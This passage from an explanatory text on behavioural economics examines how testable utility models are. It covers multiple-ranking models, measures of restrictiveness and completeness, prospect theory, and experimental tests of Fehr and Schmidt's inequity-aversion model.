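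This is correct if the claim is only that some utility function exists over outcomes described in whatever way is needed. It is wrong if the economist has fixed the outcomes in advance and added a restriction such as "more is better". Andreoni and Miller's least consistent student contradicted a model of that kind, as does anyone whose choices between cars form a cycle.

Hodgson replies by writing utility as U = f(X, E), where X is what the person consumes and E is everything about her surroundings. Even if f never changes, E is never the same twice, so any apparent inconsistency could be due to a difference in E. But an economist who says beforehand that the time of day does not matter can't later use it to explain an inconsistency, and so can turn out to be wrong. Scientists in every field have to make similar assumptions about which differences they can ignore. Hodgson notes that the predictions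 of rational choice theory depend on assumptions added to utility maximisation, and a psychological term can strengthen or weaken those assumptions. The envy formula restricts the model if it says that only the two payoffs matter, but not if "envy" may also depend on the proposer's manner, the weather, or anything else needed to fit the choice.

In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker urged economists to treat tastes as stable over time and similar across people, and to explain differences in behaviour by prices and incomes. This rules out explaining a change in behaviour by saying that someone's tastes suddenly changed. But it restricts the model only if the list of outcomes is stable too, because otherwise economists can invent new things for people to have stable tastes for. Hodgson makes this criticism of Becker's later work, in which an underlying preference function stays fixed for life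 but can be "stretched and twisted" to fit the data.

### Several selves or several rankings

Another way to explain inconsistent choices is to give the person more than one set of preferences. A diner chooses chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frogs' legs. We can explain this by giving the diner one ranking for restaurants that serve frogs' legs, where the cooks presumably know how to prepare a steak, and another for all other restaurants.

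*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) shows that if any ranking may explain any choice, a person's choices among N options can always be explained with at most N − 1 rankings. To see why, pick an option b that the person does not choose when everything is available. For each of the other options, write a ranking with that option first and b second. If she chooses something other than b, the ranking headed by her choice explains it. If she chooses b, at least one other option must be missing, and b is the best available option in the ranking headed by that missing option.

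Two rankings can therefore explain every possible pattern of choice among three options. If the car buyer picks X when she sees all three cars, the rankings X, Y, Z and Z, Y, X explain both that choice and her cycle. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as the number of options N grows, the share of patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings falls towards zero. With ten options, an economist who allows only two rankings rules out a great many patterns, whereas allowing nine rules out none.

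The number of rankings is a crude guide to how good an explanation is. A person who always takes the second-best option follows one simple rule, yet representing her choices among N options takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up, or 10 for a thousand options. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the two rankings for the diner are convincing partly because it is easy to say when each applies.

*Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows that a theory of how the selves reach a joint decision typically has no testable implications unless it limits the number of selves, even if it specifies exactly how to combine their preferences. The number of selves that guarantees a fit rises in proportion to the number of times the person violates the contraction property. A working paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2012), finds that no more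 than five selves ("reasons") are needed for each violation ("mistake") in almost all cases, given an extra assumption about how the selves' utilities scale. Anyone who explains weak self-control as a struggle between selves should therefore specify the number of selves before counting the lapses.

### What to write down before looking at the choices

An economist chose the envy formula with α = 0.5 to fit the woman who refused 2 out of 10. Before using it on anything else, the economist should write down four things.

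1. The outcomes. Here they are pairs of payoffs, one for the woman and one for the other person. Who proposed the split, and what else they could have proposed, is not part of the outcome.
2. The domain, meaning the situations that the model covers. A reasonable choice is any single division of money between strangers. Excluding a game after it has gone badly for the model would be cheating.
3. What stays fixed across situations. The woman's α should be the same for every offer and every game in the domain. If the economist expects it to vary with the stakes, she should say how.
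4. A choice that would refute the model.

Andreoni and Miller's task with 10 tokens for the student and 130 for the other person offers such a choice. If the woman takes the student's place, each extra cent of token value gives her 10 cents and the other person 130, which widens the gap by 120 cents. With α = 0.5, her utility changes by 10 − 0.5 × 120 = −50, so the formula predicts that she will set the value at zero, and it is wrong about her if she sets it at 5 cents.

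Changing α would not necessarily make the formula fit. The formula is linear in the value of the tokens, so it predicts that the student will choose either 0 or 10 cents, and allows a value in between only if α is exactly 1/12. In a second task, with 20 tokens for the student and 110 for the other person, it allows a value in between only if α is exactly 2/9. No α can therefore explain a student who chooses an intermediate value in both tasks. The counts that Andreoni and Miller report imply that six of the 34 students did this. An economist could explain their choices by making the penalty grow faster than the gap, but that would be a new formula, and she would have to find a choice that could refute it.

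## Measure how much of the fit comes from flexibility

A model can rule out some choices and still fit nearly everything that people are likely to do. Suppose an economist offers a woman 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 5 units out of 10 and records which offers she accepts. Her answers can form 32 patterns. The envy formula can produce only five of them, because a larger α makes her refuse more of the low offers but never an equal split. But almost anyone who accepts one offer would also accept a larger one, and only six patterns are consistent in this way. The envy formula fits all six except the one in which she refuses every offer, so a good fit to her answers is only weak evidence of envy.

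Counting parameters is a common way to allow for flexibility, but it can mislead badly, because a model with only one parameter can fit any set of answers. For example, the parameter could be a long decimal between 0 and 1. Its first two digits would be the predicted answer to the first question on a scale from 0 to 99, the next two would be the predicted answer to the second, and so on. Every possible set of answers would then match some value of the parameter.

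### Fitting made-up data

*How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2026) sets out a more direct method:

1. State the background conditions that the data should meet, such as that nobody refuses an offer after accepting a smaller one.
2. Generate many data sets at random from all those that meet the conditions.
3. Fit the model to each one and record how far its best fit is from the data.
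4. Divide the model's average error by the average error of a simple baseline on the same data.

The result is the model's restrictiveness:

r = E[d(M, f)] / E[d(b, f)]

Here f is a made-up data set, b is the baseline's prediction, and E is the average over all the made-up data sets. The term d(M, f) is the distance from f to the closest prediction model M can make. If r is 0, the model can fit any made-up data set that meets the conditions, and if r is 1, it fits such data no better than the baseline.

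For the woman with five offers, our baseline is selfishness, which predicts that she accepts everything, and we count wrong predictions as the error. Over the six consistent patterns, the baseline makes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 mistakes, or 2.5 on average. The envy formula makes one mistake in the last pattern and none in the others, an average of 1/6. Dividing this by 2.5 gives a restrictiveness of 1/15, or about 0.07. If we drop the background condition and use all 32 patterns, the restrictiveness rises to 0.53. Most of the 0.53 comes from ruling out patterns in which she accepts a small offer and refuses a larger one, which has nothing to do with envy.

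An older measure, by Reinhard Selten, is the share of possible data sets that a model fits exactly. Fudenberg and colleagues use a small example to show that this ignores how close the model comes to fitting the others. Suppose the data consist of two numbers between 0 and 1, such as the share of people who accept an offer of 2 and the share who accept an offer of 4. Each data set is then a point in a square. One model requires the second number to be larger, which allows half of the square. Another divides the square like a chessboard and allows only alternate cells, which also make up half of it. The two models are equally demanding by Selten's measure, but every point in the square is in or near a cell that the chessboard model allows, so that model can come close to fitting any data set. With a baseline that predicts one half for both numbers, they calculate a restrictiveness of about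 0.30 for the first model and about 0.02 for the chessboard model.

### Twenty-five lotteries

A model that rules out a great deal is useless if people do what it rules out. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore combine restrictiveness with completeness, an earlier measure of how well a model predicts real data:

κ = (baseline's error − model's error) / (baseline's error − smallest achievable error)

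The smallest achievable error is usually above zero because people respond differently to the same situation. Fudenberg and Liang (2020), in *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories*, give an example from games that people play for the first time. Random guessing gets a player's move wrong 66% of the time, and the best possible rule gets it wrong 32% of the time. A model in which players differ in how many steps of reasoning they take is wrong 40% of the time. It achieves 26 of the 34 possible percentage points of improvement, so its completeness is 76%.

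The main application in the 2026 article uses an experiment in which 179 people stated how much certain money they would accept in place of each of 25 lotteries. Each lottery had two possible prizes. Cumulative prospect theory, in the version used here, gives a lottery the value

w(p) · v(larger prize) + (1 − w(p)) · v(smaller prize)

where p is the probability of the larger prize, v(z) = zᵃ and w(p) = h·pᶜ / (h·pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ). The parameter a makes further money count for less as the prize grows. The parameter c bends the weights that people give to probabilities, so that they may overweight small chances and underweight large ones, and h raises or lowers all the weights. A rival model, disappointment aversion, has only two parameters. It keeps a and adds a dislike of results worse than the certain amount one would have accepted instead.

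Prospect theory achieved a completeness of 95%, and disappointment aversion 27%. Fudenberg and colleagues then generated 1,000 sets of made-up answers, requiring every answer to lie between the two prizes and every clearly better lottery to get a higher answer. With each lottery's average payout as the baseline, prospect theory had a restrictiveness of 0.28 and disappointment aversion 0.47. Prospect theory would have fit almost any answers well if they came from people who prefer better lotteries. Disappointment aversion rules out more, but people actually do much of what it rules out.

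Fudenberg and colleagues obtained the 95% by estimating the model's parameters on nine tenths of the data and testing them on the rest, ten times over. This prevents a model from scoring well by fitting noise. But a very flexible model can still score well, because with enough data it can learn almost any regular pattern, and the same pattern will appear in the remaining tenth.

Comparing a model with and without a parameter shows whether the parameter is worth having. Adding c to any version of prospect theory greatly improved completeness and reduced restrictiveness only modestly. Adding h greatly reduced restrictiveness for a small gain in completeness. The disappointment parameter also mostly added flexibility. Prospect theory with c alone was both more complete and more restrictive than the full disappointment model, which has twice as many parameters.

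A parameter with a psychological name can add very little flexibility. Fudenberg and Liang describe 14 games, out of 86, in which a machine-learning algorithm predicted play correctly and a simple model did not. The simple model assumed that players choose the best reply to an opponent who moves at random. In the 14 games, players tended to choose an action with nearly the same average payoff as that reply but less risk. Adding one parameter for risk aversion let the simple model predict at least as well as the algorithm, and the extended model still had a restrictiveness of 0.91.

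Restrictiveness also depends on the choices being modelled. Prospect theory's restrictiveness was 0.57 for lotteries with three possible prizes and 0.83 for lotteries with six. Its psychological terms therefore restrict choices between the simplest gambles rather little, and choices between more complicated ones a good deal. To find out whether a term has content, an economist should calculate restrictiveness for the choices she means to explain.

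The background conditions mattered much less here than in the example with five offers. Dropping the requirement that better lotteries get higher answers raised the restrictiveness of prospect theory only from 0.28 to 0.29, because the errors of the model and the baseline grew in nearly the same proportion. In *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) replace the 25 lotteries with all possible two-prize lotteries and draw whole curves of made-up answers at random. Their results are consistent with the earlier ones. They also warn that the choice of distance between prediction and data can determine the result. Under one distance they discuss, every refutable model with finitely many parameters looks fully restrictive in the limit. Their list of applications includes a 2022 article by Manuel Schwaninger on concern for others in bargaining,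 which covers models of inequity aversion.

### Predicting without refitting

Berg and Gigerenzer's comparison separates fitting from predicting more sharply. Once prospect theory's parameters were fixed at their 1992 values, it did worse than the priority heuristic, a rule with no adjustable parameters that Gigerenzer and two colleagues published in 2006. For gambles with only gains, the rule first compares the worst prizes and picks the gamble with the better one if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize. If they don't, it picks the gamble with the lower chance of the worst prize, provided the chances differ by at least ten percentage points. Otherwise, it picks the gamble with the larger best prize. In Allais's first problem, the worst prizes are 100 and 0 and a tenth of the largest prize is 50, so the rule picks the certain 100.

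The comparison is fair to the extent that neither the rule nor the 1992 version of prospect theory could adapt to the new choices. But the rule's designers had already chosen the tenth, the ten percentage points and the order of the steps, with decades of published experiments to draw on, so "no adjustable parameters" describes only the finished rule. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum argued in 2008 that the rule fails on published choices that its designers had not reviewed. He also argued that the percentage of majority choices predicted is a poor score when the parameters are badly estimated, and that prospect theory with properly estimated parameters does at least as well on the designers' own data. Estimating the parameters properly partly brings back the fitting that the comparison tried to avoid, so the rule's failures on other choices are the more damaging objection.

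Testing a theory with a single old set of parameter values is also rather harsh. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) instead draws values at random from the range that earlier studies make plausible, and calculates the average error of the resulting predictions on the same 25 lotteries. Its baseline is the midpoint between the two prizes, so its completeness figures are not comparable with those above. Expected utility in the table is the standard theory with the single parameter a.

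| Model | Completeness when fitted | Completeness with values from earlier studies | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.97 | 0.64 | 66% |
| Expected utility | 0.62 | 0.52 | 85% |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.63 | 0.02 | 3% |

With parameter values from earlier studies, prospect theory predicts about as well as its two rivals do after fitting. For example, one lottery has a 95% chance of paying 20 Swiss francs and otherwise pays nothing. In a later sample from the same city, 78% of people had parameters of about a = 0.90, c = 0.43 and h = 0.86. The formula predicts an answer of 14.6 francs for them and 18.7 francs for the other 22%, who weighted probabilities almost in proportion. The average of the two predictions, weighted by those shares, is 15.5 francs, and the actual average answer was 15.16.

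Prospect theory loses a third of its completeness partly because Einsiedler's score averages the errors of separate draws, which penalises uncertainty about the values as well as wrong values. When she drew values evenly from the whole permitted range, prospect theory scored −0.50, worse than the midpoint, although the average of those same predictions scored 0.81. The test is also not wholly independent, because her values for prospect theory come from a survey of 166 papers, including the one that supplied the lotteries. Still, she finds that prospect theory becomes about as restrictive as disappointment aversion once both must use values from earlier studies. Economists can therefore give a flexible formula empirical content by committing to parameter values, and they could do the same for the envy formula.

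### Choosing among 526 formulas

Economists can also gain flexibility by trying many formulas and reporting only the best. Suppose 526 rules each predict 20 yes-or-no choices by tossing a coin. The chance that at least one gets 16 or more right is about 96%, and that rule would look impressive to a reader who didn't know about the others.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) compares 526 utility functions for choices that affect another person. The functions differ in 17 on-off settings, such as whether to include altruism, whether envy and guilt have separate weights, and whether the terms have exponents. The data came from 73 students, who gave about 120 responses each. The students chose between two divisions of points, with every payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5, and predicted one another's choices. The winning function has seven parameters: four weights, on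 one's own payoff, the other person's payoff, being behind and being ahead, and three exponents.

Luck matters much less with thousands of responses than it does among the coin-tossers. But Stanley and colleagues ranked the formulas by the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit and doesn't adjust for the number of formulas compared. The penalty also looks too small. They fitted separate parameters for each of the 73 students, so the top-ranked formula has 7 × 73 = 511 fitted values, yet the published scores imply a penalty of about 62 points, which is the amount for seven. The best four-parameter formula has 219 fewer fitted values, and its misfit is about 264 points higher. Even a much milder penalty of 2 points per fitted value would raise the seven-parameter formula's score by 438 points relative to the simpler one, which would put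 the simpler formula ahead.

Stanley and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated participants, and with enough choices from each, it picked the formula that had generated them. But they concentrated on data generated by the seven-parameter winner, so the test is weaker evidence that the procedure would choose a simpler formula if one were correct. One could check this by treating the whole list as a single flexible model, fitting all 526 formulas to each set of made-up choices and recording the error of the best one. The average of those errors would show how much the list as a whole rules out.

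The list also affects what the weights mean. Stanley and colleagues point out that if a formula has no term for altruism, concern for the other person shows up as a dislike of inequality. Their winning formula includes both, and under it people disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of the usual finding. An economist who reads the weight on being ahead as guilt may therefore reach a different conclusion about how guilty people feel simply because she added a term.

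Restrictiveness and completeness depend only on a model's predictions, so neither can show which name is right. The spite formula x − s·y, with 0 ≤ s < 1, produces the same five patterns of answers to the five offers as the envy formula. Its restrictiveness is therefore also 0.07, and its completeness will equal the envy formula's whatever the woman answers.

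## Test an envy or status term on choices it was not fitted to

An economist can't separate envy from spite by making more offers of the same kind. She can learn more by estimating a weight from one kind of choice and then using it, unchanged, to predict another. Economists have often tried this with inequity aversion, which adds a penalty for having more than others (guilt) to the envy formula. For two people, Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, write it as

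U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The letters x, y and α mean the same as before. The weight on guilt, β, is unrelated to the β in models of present bias. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α. Someone who gives 1 unit to a poorer person loses that unit but narrows the gap by 2, so she gives willingly only if β is above 0.5. If β were 1, she would be ready to throw away a unit to reduce her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A person with an α of 4 would pay 1 unit to reduce a richer person's payoff by 1.25 units.

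### From refusals to a number

Suppose a proposer offers a share s of a total of 1 and keeps 1 − s. If s is less than half, the responder trails by 1 − 2s, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) and refusing is worth 0. She accepts if s(1 + 2α) is greater than α. The smallest share she will accept is therefore

s* = α / (1 + 2α), which gives α = s* / (1 − 2s*).

A man who refuses every share below 0.3 and accepts every share above it has an α of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. A cutoff of 0.2 corresponds to an α of 1/3, and a cutoff of about 0.44 to an α of 4. In this model, even the most envious person accepts a share of half or more, because the envy penalty is then zero and the guilt penalty is smaller than the money.

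The woman who refused 2 out of 10 has revealed less than this man has. Her refusal shows only that her α is at least 1/3. If she also accepts 3, her α is at most 0.75. The economist's 0.5 was one of many values that would have fitted.

The same man now chooses between 5 units each and 6 for himself with 12 for somebody else. The equal split is worth 5 to him and the other option is worth 6 − 0.75 × 6 = 1.5, so the formula predicts that he will give up a unit to avoid falling behind. It predicts the same choice if the other person would get 8, since 6 − 0.75 × 2 = 4.5, but it predicts that he will take the 6 if the other person would get 7, since 6 − 0.75 × 1 = 5.25. If he takes the 6 when the other person would get 12, either the formula is wrong about him or his α differs between the two tasks.

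A selfish person would always take the 6, so these choices separate envy from selfishness. They do not separate envy from spite, because the spiteful utility function x − (3/7)y gives the same cutoff of 0.3 and the same switch between 7 and 8. A choice in which he never gets less than the other person would separate them. For example, he could get 5 either way and decide whether the other person gets 5 or 1. He would choose 1 if he were spiteful, but never if he were averse to inequity.

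### When refusing costs the proposer nothing

In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer loses her own share, but the proposer keeps his. Accepting a share s below half is still worth s − α(1 − 2s). Refusing now leaves her with nothing and the proposer with 1 − s, which is worth −α(1 − s). Accepting is better by

s − α(1 − 2s) + α(1 − s) = s(1 + α).

This is above 0 for every positive offer, whatever the value of α, so the formula always predicts acceptance. Envy adds to the gain from accepting. The man with an α of 0.75 gets −2.5 from accepting 2 out of 10 and −6 from refusing it. The selfishness and spite formulas also predict acceptance, so a refusal counts against all three.

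Experiments differ on how often responders refuse unfair offers in the impunity game. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick found in 1995 that they rarely did, according to *Blaming the Messenger* (Eckel and Gintis, 2009). But *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi and colleagues, 2009) found that 30–40% of responders refused, compared with 60–70% in the ultimatum game. The rate was similar when the proposer never learned of the refusal, so these responders were not trying to send him a message. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* objects that they may still have cared what the experimenters thought of them. It reports that people still refused some unfair offers in private, though fewer than in public.

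Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, ran the ultimatum game and the impunity game with the same participants. Proposers chose between an equal split and a split of 80 to 20 without knowing which game they were in, so unfair offers were equally common in both. Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game. They reported more anger in the impunity game, although they refused less, and the activity of their frowning muscles did not predict refusals.

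Yamagishi's group attributed the earlier disagreement to Bolton and Zwick not using the words "accept" and "reject". Buskens and colleagues used those words and still saw few refusals, so wording alone does not explain the disagreement. They suspect that responders in Yamagishi's experiments, which used some offers set in advance, doubted whether their decisions affected a real proposer.

Inequity aversion requires that refusals in the ultimatum game depend on the proposer losing money. Most do if Buskens and colleagues are right, but up to half may have another source if Yamagishi and colleagues are right. Suppose 65 of 100 responders refuse an offer of 2 out of 10 in the ultimatum game, and 35 of them would also refuse it in the impunity game. An economist who saw only the ultimatum game would give all 65 an α of at least 1/3, including the 35 whose refusals in the impunity game would contradict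 the formula.

Even when the proposer does lose money, the responder may not be trying to narrow the gap. Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999) compared ultimatum games in which proposers did and did not learn how responders had answered. The payoffs were the same, so the formula predicts the same rate of refusal. Responders often refused unfair offers even when the proposer would not find out, but they refused more often when he would. Abbink and his co-authors suggest that responders wanted proposers to learn that people like them were tough.

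In *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes*, a brain-scanning study of both games, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people refused than when they accepted, but only in the ultimatum game, where refusing punishes the proposer. This region, whose disruption made responders accept more low offers, may therefore have more to do with giving up money to punish someone than with disliking a small share.

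### Several proposers and one responder

The inequity-aversion model makes its strongest prediction for a game in which several proposers compete to split a sum of money with one responder. Each proposer offers her a share, and she can either accept the highest offer or refuse it. If she accepts, the winning proposer keeps the rest and the other proposers get nothing. The model predicts that she will receive the whole sum, however envy and guilt are distributed among the players.

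With more than two players, Fehr and Schmidt compare each person with every other player and divide the total penalties by the number of other players. Take nine proposers and one responder, and suppose that the highest offer s is at least half. A losing proposer has 0, while the winner has 1 − s and the responder has s. He trails the two of them by 1 in total, so his utility is −α/9. The winner has 1 − s, trails the responder by 2s − 1, and leads each of the eight losers by 1 − s. Subtracting the loser's utility from the winner's gives

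(1 − s) · (1 + 2α/9 − 8β/9).

This is above 0 for every s below 1, because β is below 1. Each proposer therefore prefers winning to losing at any offer below the whole amount, and can guarantee a win by offering slightly more than the others. The bidding stops only when at least two of them offer the whole amount.

Envy makes a proposer bid more eagerly. At an offer of 0.8, winning rather than losing is worth 0.20 to a selfish proposer and about 0.23 to one with an α of 0.75 and no guilt. He can't prevent somebody from getting more than he does, so he may as well take the winner's share himself.

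Alvin Roth and three colleagues ran this game with nine proposers in four countries. According to Fehr and Schmidt, offers reached the predicted level within about five or six rounds in all four, although responders refused more ultimatum offers in Slovenia and the United States than in Japan and Israel. If the responder had regularly ended up with 60%, no permitted values of α and β in their model would have explained it. The result shows that people who insist on a decent share in one game may compete fiercely in another without any change in what they want. It is not evidence of envy, because the selfish model also predicts that the responder gets everything.

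To separate envy from selfishness, Fehr and Schmidt propose letting the responder choose any offer and then letting the chosen proposer withdraw it. If he withdraws, everyone gets nothing. A selfish proposer never withdraws an offer that leaves him some money. An envious proposer with an α of 0.75 and no guilt would withdraw any offer above about 0.93, because his envy of the responder's larger share would outweigh the little he keeps. A responder who expects this may do better to pick a lower offer.

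When one proposer faces several competing responders, the prediction is less precise. If at least one responder has an α of 0, the proposer offers nothing and somebody accepts. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30% of people have an α of 0, so a group of five responders has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of including at least one. They call this roughly consistent with an experiment in which 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero by the last round. However, the 83% is a share of groups, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the 71% of individual responders.

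### The dispute over the parameters

In most games, the model's predictions depend on how many people have each combination of weights. Fehr and Schmidt chose one distribution for their 1999 article and another for three later papers on employment contracts.

| 1999 article | Share of people | Contract papers | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 0 | 30% | α = 0, β = 0 | 60% |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 30% | α = 2, β = 0.6 | 40% |
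| α = 1, β = 0.6 | 30% | | |
| α = 4, β = 0.6 | 10% | | |

The choice of 0.6 for β matters in an experiment that Fehr ran with Simon Gächter. Each of four players could put money into a common pot, and every unit put in paid 0.4 to each player. A selfish player contributes nothing, because he loses 0.6 on each unit. When players could also pay to reduce one another's earnings, about 80% contributed everything in the last round. Fehr and Schmidt attribute this to a minority with strong envy and a β of at least 0.6, who are willing to contribute if the others do and envious enough to punish anyone who doesn't. With the 1999 distribution, 61% of groups meet the conditions for full cooperation.

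Shaked (2006), in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, objects that the ultimatum game does not support these values. Proposers who offer half reveal only that their β is at least 0.5, so any value from 0.5 to 1 would fit them. Fehr and Schmidt picked the lowest value that works in the experiment with punishment. They also had to assume that people with a high β have a high α, although their ultimatum data came from separate groups of offers and refusals and could not show how the two weights are related. Shaked concludes that they chose the parameters using some of the data they meant to explain.

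Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used this work as a case study of how experimental economists could raise their standards. They accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the parameters whenever new data required it, citing the contract papers.

Fehr and Schmidt (2009) reply in *On Inequity Aversion* that they never claimed to have found a unique distribution. They wanted to know whether one distribution that fits the ultimatum game is also consistent with other games, and at the time they called this test "rather crude". They used only two types of people in the contract papers because the calculations with four were very tedious, and they kept those two types the same in all three papers. They also make the same charge against Binmore and Shaked, arguing that the social norms the two prefer as an explanation can fit any result without a theory of which norm applies in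 which situation.

Fehr and Schmidt add that some of their conclusions don't depend on the distribution. Under a trust contract, an employer pays a generous wage first and hopes for hard work in return. Under a bonus contract, the employer promises a voluntary bonus after the work is done. Their model predicts that bonus contracts do better whatever the mix of fair and selfish people, and employers chose them in 88% of cases. The two-type distribution predicted an average effort of 5.4, close to the actual 5.2, but it predicted an average bonus of 6.2, and employers paid 10.4.

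Neither side persuaded the other. Binmore and Shaked, in a rejoinder under the same title, say that nobody had disputed the facts in their case study and that the only remaining question was whether this way of proceeding is scientific. Eckel and Gintis think scepticism is right when accepting a theory but not when proposing one, and note that many experimenters had gone on to test inequity aversion against its rivals. Cooper and Kagel (2009), in *Other Regarding Preferences*, see clear problems with the model but think that holding it to its exact predictions is too strict. They credit it with bringing together a large body of results in a form that economists could work with.

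The two distributions predict different offers from a selfish proposer in the ultimatum game, so the change was more than a simplification. Under the 1999 distribution, his best offer is a third, which 90% of responders accept, so he earns 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.6 on average. Under the contract distribution, 60% of responders accept practically anything, so he earns 0.6 on average whether he offers next to nothing or offers 0.4, which everyone accepts. The second distribution therefore fits badly with the finding that proposers almost never offer less than a fifth. This does not refute Fehr and Schmidt's theory, because they did not use the contract papers to test it. But it does mean that they have not shown one distribution to be consistent with all the games.

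Shaked is right that the fit to the experiment with punishment is not independent support. But he goes too far in concluding that the theory explains nothing beyond what its adjustable parameters allow. No choice of parameters lets the model predict an equal division between the responder and a winning proposer when proposers compete, or any refusals in the impunity game.

### The same people in four games

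Suppose half of one group refuse low offers, and half of another group share equally when they are free to keep everything. The model may fit both results even if the people in each group who would refuse low offers are not the ones who would share equally. To find out whether α and β describe individuals, an experimenter has to observe the same people in several games.

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, ran this test with 72 students, none of them economists. Each student played four games in every role, without learning the results until the end, and received the earnings from one game picked at random. The researchers could not calculate clear weights from the answers of 11 students, which left 61.

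The researchers estimated each student's α from the offers the student refused in an ultimatum game over £20. To find β, they asked each student to choose between keeping £20 while the other person got nothing and an equal payment to both, which varied from £0 to £20. Keeping the £20 is worth 20 − 20β, so a student who is indifferent between that and £12 each has a β of 0.4.

The other choices then provided tests. In one game, the first player cooperated or defected, and the second player saw this before responding. Each earned £14 if both cooperated and £10 if both defected. If only one defected, he earned £17 and the other earned £7. After the first player has cooperated, defecting is worth 17 − 10β to the second player and cooperating is worth 14, so he should defect if β is below 0.3. In another game, two students could contribute to a common pot that returned £0.70 to each for every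 pound contributed, and a student with a β below 0.3 should contribute nothing.

The prediction for the first player in the cooperation game depends on that player's beliefs. Blanco and colleagues calculated that a player who knew how guilt was distributed among the students should cooperate only if α is below 0.52. The table compares the number of students whose weights predict each choice with the number who made it.

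| Choice, and the weight that points to it | Weight points to it | Made the choice | Made it, of those it points to | Made it, of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game (β above 0.5) | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the pot (β below 0.3) | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first player (α below 0.52) | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
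| Defect after the other has cooperated (β below 0.3) | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

The first row leaves out two students who offered more than half, since no weights in the model can explain such offers. Students with a β below 0.5 may also offer half if they expect lower offers to be refused, so the model's prediction is less strict in that row than in the others.

In the first three rows, the model predicted the totals fairly well but was mostly wrong about which students would make which choice. Of the 20 students it predicted would contribute nothing, 13 put money into the pot. In the last row, far more students defected than the model predicted, but those with little guilt were more likely to defect, as the model predicted.

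Other assumptions of the model also failed for individuals. Envy and guilt were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), and 23 of the 61 students had a β larger than their α. Yet when Blanco and colleagues estimated a single pair of weights from everyone's choices together, they got an α of 0.91 and a β of 0.38. These are close to the averages of the 1999 distribution, 0.85 and 0.315, so the pooled estimates alone would have seemed to confirm the model.

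Measurement error may account for some of the failure, because each weight comes from one list of choices, and a careless answer would weaken any link with the other games. But students who returned cooperation also tended to offer more in the ultimatum game (a correlation of 0.49) and contribute more to the pot (0.41), so their choices were not random. Blanco and colleagues think that the model captures different motives in different games, and that a person who has one of these motives strongly need not have the others. If so, α can help predict how a group will behave even though it is a poor measure of how envious any member is.

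### What else the proposer could have offered

Rabin's experiment with Charness suggested that people respond to one another's intentions as well as to payoffs. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this with the ultimatum game in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003). The proposer could always keep 8 and offer 2, and the experimenters varied the only other split he could propose.

| The proposer's alternative | Responders who refused 2 out of 10 |
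|---|---|
| 5 for each | 44% |
| 2 for himself, 8 for the responder | 27% |
| None (the same split again) | 18% |
| 10 for himself, nothing for the responder | 9% |

To explain why a responder refuses an offer of 2 out of 10, the envy parameter α must be at least 1/3. By this measure, 44% of people are that envious when the proposer could have split the money equally, but 9% are when the proposer's only alternative was a less generous offer. Inequity aversion may still explain some refusals, since 18% of responders refused when the proposer had no choice.

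Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out of their 1999 model to keep it simple, but suggested that α and β could represent a concern with intentions as well as equality. Under this broader reading, Falk's result doesn't refute the formula, but α becomes harder to use elsewhere, because an α that includes resentment should change with the proposer's alternatives and the formula doesn't specify by how much.

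The same difficulty affects estimates that combine many experiments. A 2022 meta-analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi pooled 85 estimates from 26 articles and found an average α of about 0.43 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.62) and an average β of about 0.29 (0.22 to 0.36). An α of 0.43 implies that a responder refuses offers below 23% of the total. The estimates varied a great deal with the task and the people studied, so these averages are reasonable starting guesses for a new experiment but not values that hold for all people and tasks.

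### Wanting to be ahead

Fehr and Schmidt require β to be at least 0, which rules out people who enjoy having more than others. They believe that such people exist, but left them out because they hardly affect the results of the games in the 1999 article. In the ultimatum game, for instance, a selfish proposer who knows the responder's cutoff offers the least the responder will accept, whether or not he also enjoys being ahead. The games that made inequity aversion popular are therefore poor tests of a taste for status.

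The last question in Blanco's task for measuring guilt is a better place to look for a negative β. Students chose between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other person and £20 for each. Six of the 61 left the other person with nothing, although sharing was free. This is only weak evidence of a negative β, because a student with a β of 0 would be indifferent between the two options. A choice in which avoiding equality costs money would be a stronger test. For a student with a β of −0.2, £17 for themselves and nothing for the other person is worth 17 + 0.2 × 17 = 20.4, while £20 each is worth 20, so the student should give up £3 to avoid the equal split.

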